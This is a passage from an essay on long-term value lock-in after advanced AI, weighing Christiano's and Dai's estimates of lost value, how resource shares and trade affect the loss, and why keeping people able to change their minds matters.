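Christiano's 10% and Dai's 50% are guesses about how much value would be lost, not what share of people would be locked in. They also include losses without any lock-in, such as a society spending a galaxy's resources on a monument nobody much likes. Christiano thought the ability to lock in a poor view was the main cause of the easy losses, so most of his 10% is relevant to this dispute. Dai did not break down his 50% by cause. Both figures are averages over possible futures, so an expected loss of 10% could mean a certain loss of a tenth or a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

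Dai's main reason was that good habits of reasoning may depend on competition. Dai argued that our present habits came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies copied them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. People also think and speak largely to impress others, and it is unclear what would motivate them once AIs competed on their behalf. Dai already saw signs of decline, and knew people who had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen and could not be persuaded otherwise.

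Christiano replied that he saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be common. He argued that violence or insecure property had played an essential part in many societies' severe declines, whereas the future he had in mind would be safe and rich. Dai accepted that nobody has direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but asked what would make nearly everyone recover from bad ideas.

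Much of the disagreement between Dai and Christiano is about *b* in the entry-and-exit model. Dai's examples show that intelligent people get stuck, but the examples cover only a few years. Christiano's evidence comes from societies in which nobody had an AI to keep them stuck, so it may overstate how easily people would recover in future. Neither gives a good reason to expect a particular value of *b*. Even Christiano considered the problem about as important as AI alignment and far more neglected.

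### People, resources and value

If a tenth of humanity had their values locked in, they might own much more or less than a tenth of the universe's resources, and the share of value lost could differ from both figures. Multiplying their share of resources by the fraction of potential value lost on those resources gives an estimate of the loss.

A group's share of resources depends on when people divide them up. In the epilogue discussed under *AI 2040 Plan A*, everyone alive gets an equal claim on space. If that happened in 2040, the Amish would get less than 0.01% between them. Their descendants might outnumber everyone else three centuries later, but billions of them would be splitting the same small share. Hanson's kind of selection could therefore change who most people are without changing who owns most galaxies, unless property rights failed or later generations redistributed resources.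 Slow accumulation, by contrast, could bring galaxies under locked-in values, because an owner who locks in her values at the age of 500 still owns her galaxy.

The fraction of value lost is harder to judge. The defender of the foresight view had some reason to hope that life under an enforced faith could still be good, because a creed leaves people free to choose much of what they do. People whose belief in God is fixed can still fall in love, write music and study black holes, and their colonies might contain far more happiness than Earth does now.

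A future can be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible. *No Easy Eutopia* describes the view that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best achievable one. It measures the shortfall by the gambles a person would accept. If you would rather take an even chance of the best future or early extinction than be certain of a religious colony's future, you think the best future is more than twice as good as the colony's. Someone who loves the colony's music might still take that gamble if the colony contained trillions of digital minds and its creed forbade recognising them as people.

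If a tenth of resources were locked in and produced 90% of their potential value, the total loss would be 1% of the potential value. If they produced 5%, the loss would be 9.5%. The original objector, who called the loss "incredibly significant", could be right in both cases, since even 1% of the reachable universe is tens of millions of galaxies.

Trade might reduce the loss. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* asks whether people with the best values could get much of what they want by bargaining with everyone else, even if they were a minority. A believer who cared mainly about her own congregation might gladly give up the use of distant stars if others promised to leave the congregation alone, but she would have nothing to trade if her creed claimed every star for God.

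What counts as a loss also depends on who is right. A devout Muslim could regard a universe that kept the faith as a success, and one full of people whose assistants kept them atheists as a disaster. The same equation describes both outcomes. Someone unsure whether Islam or atheism is right has a reason to want *b* above zero for everybody, because people who can still change their minds can still correct a mistake.
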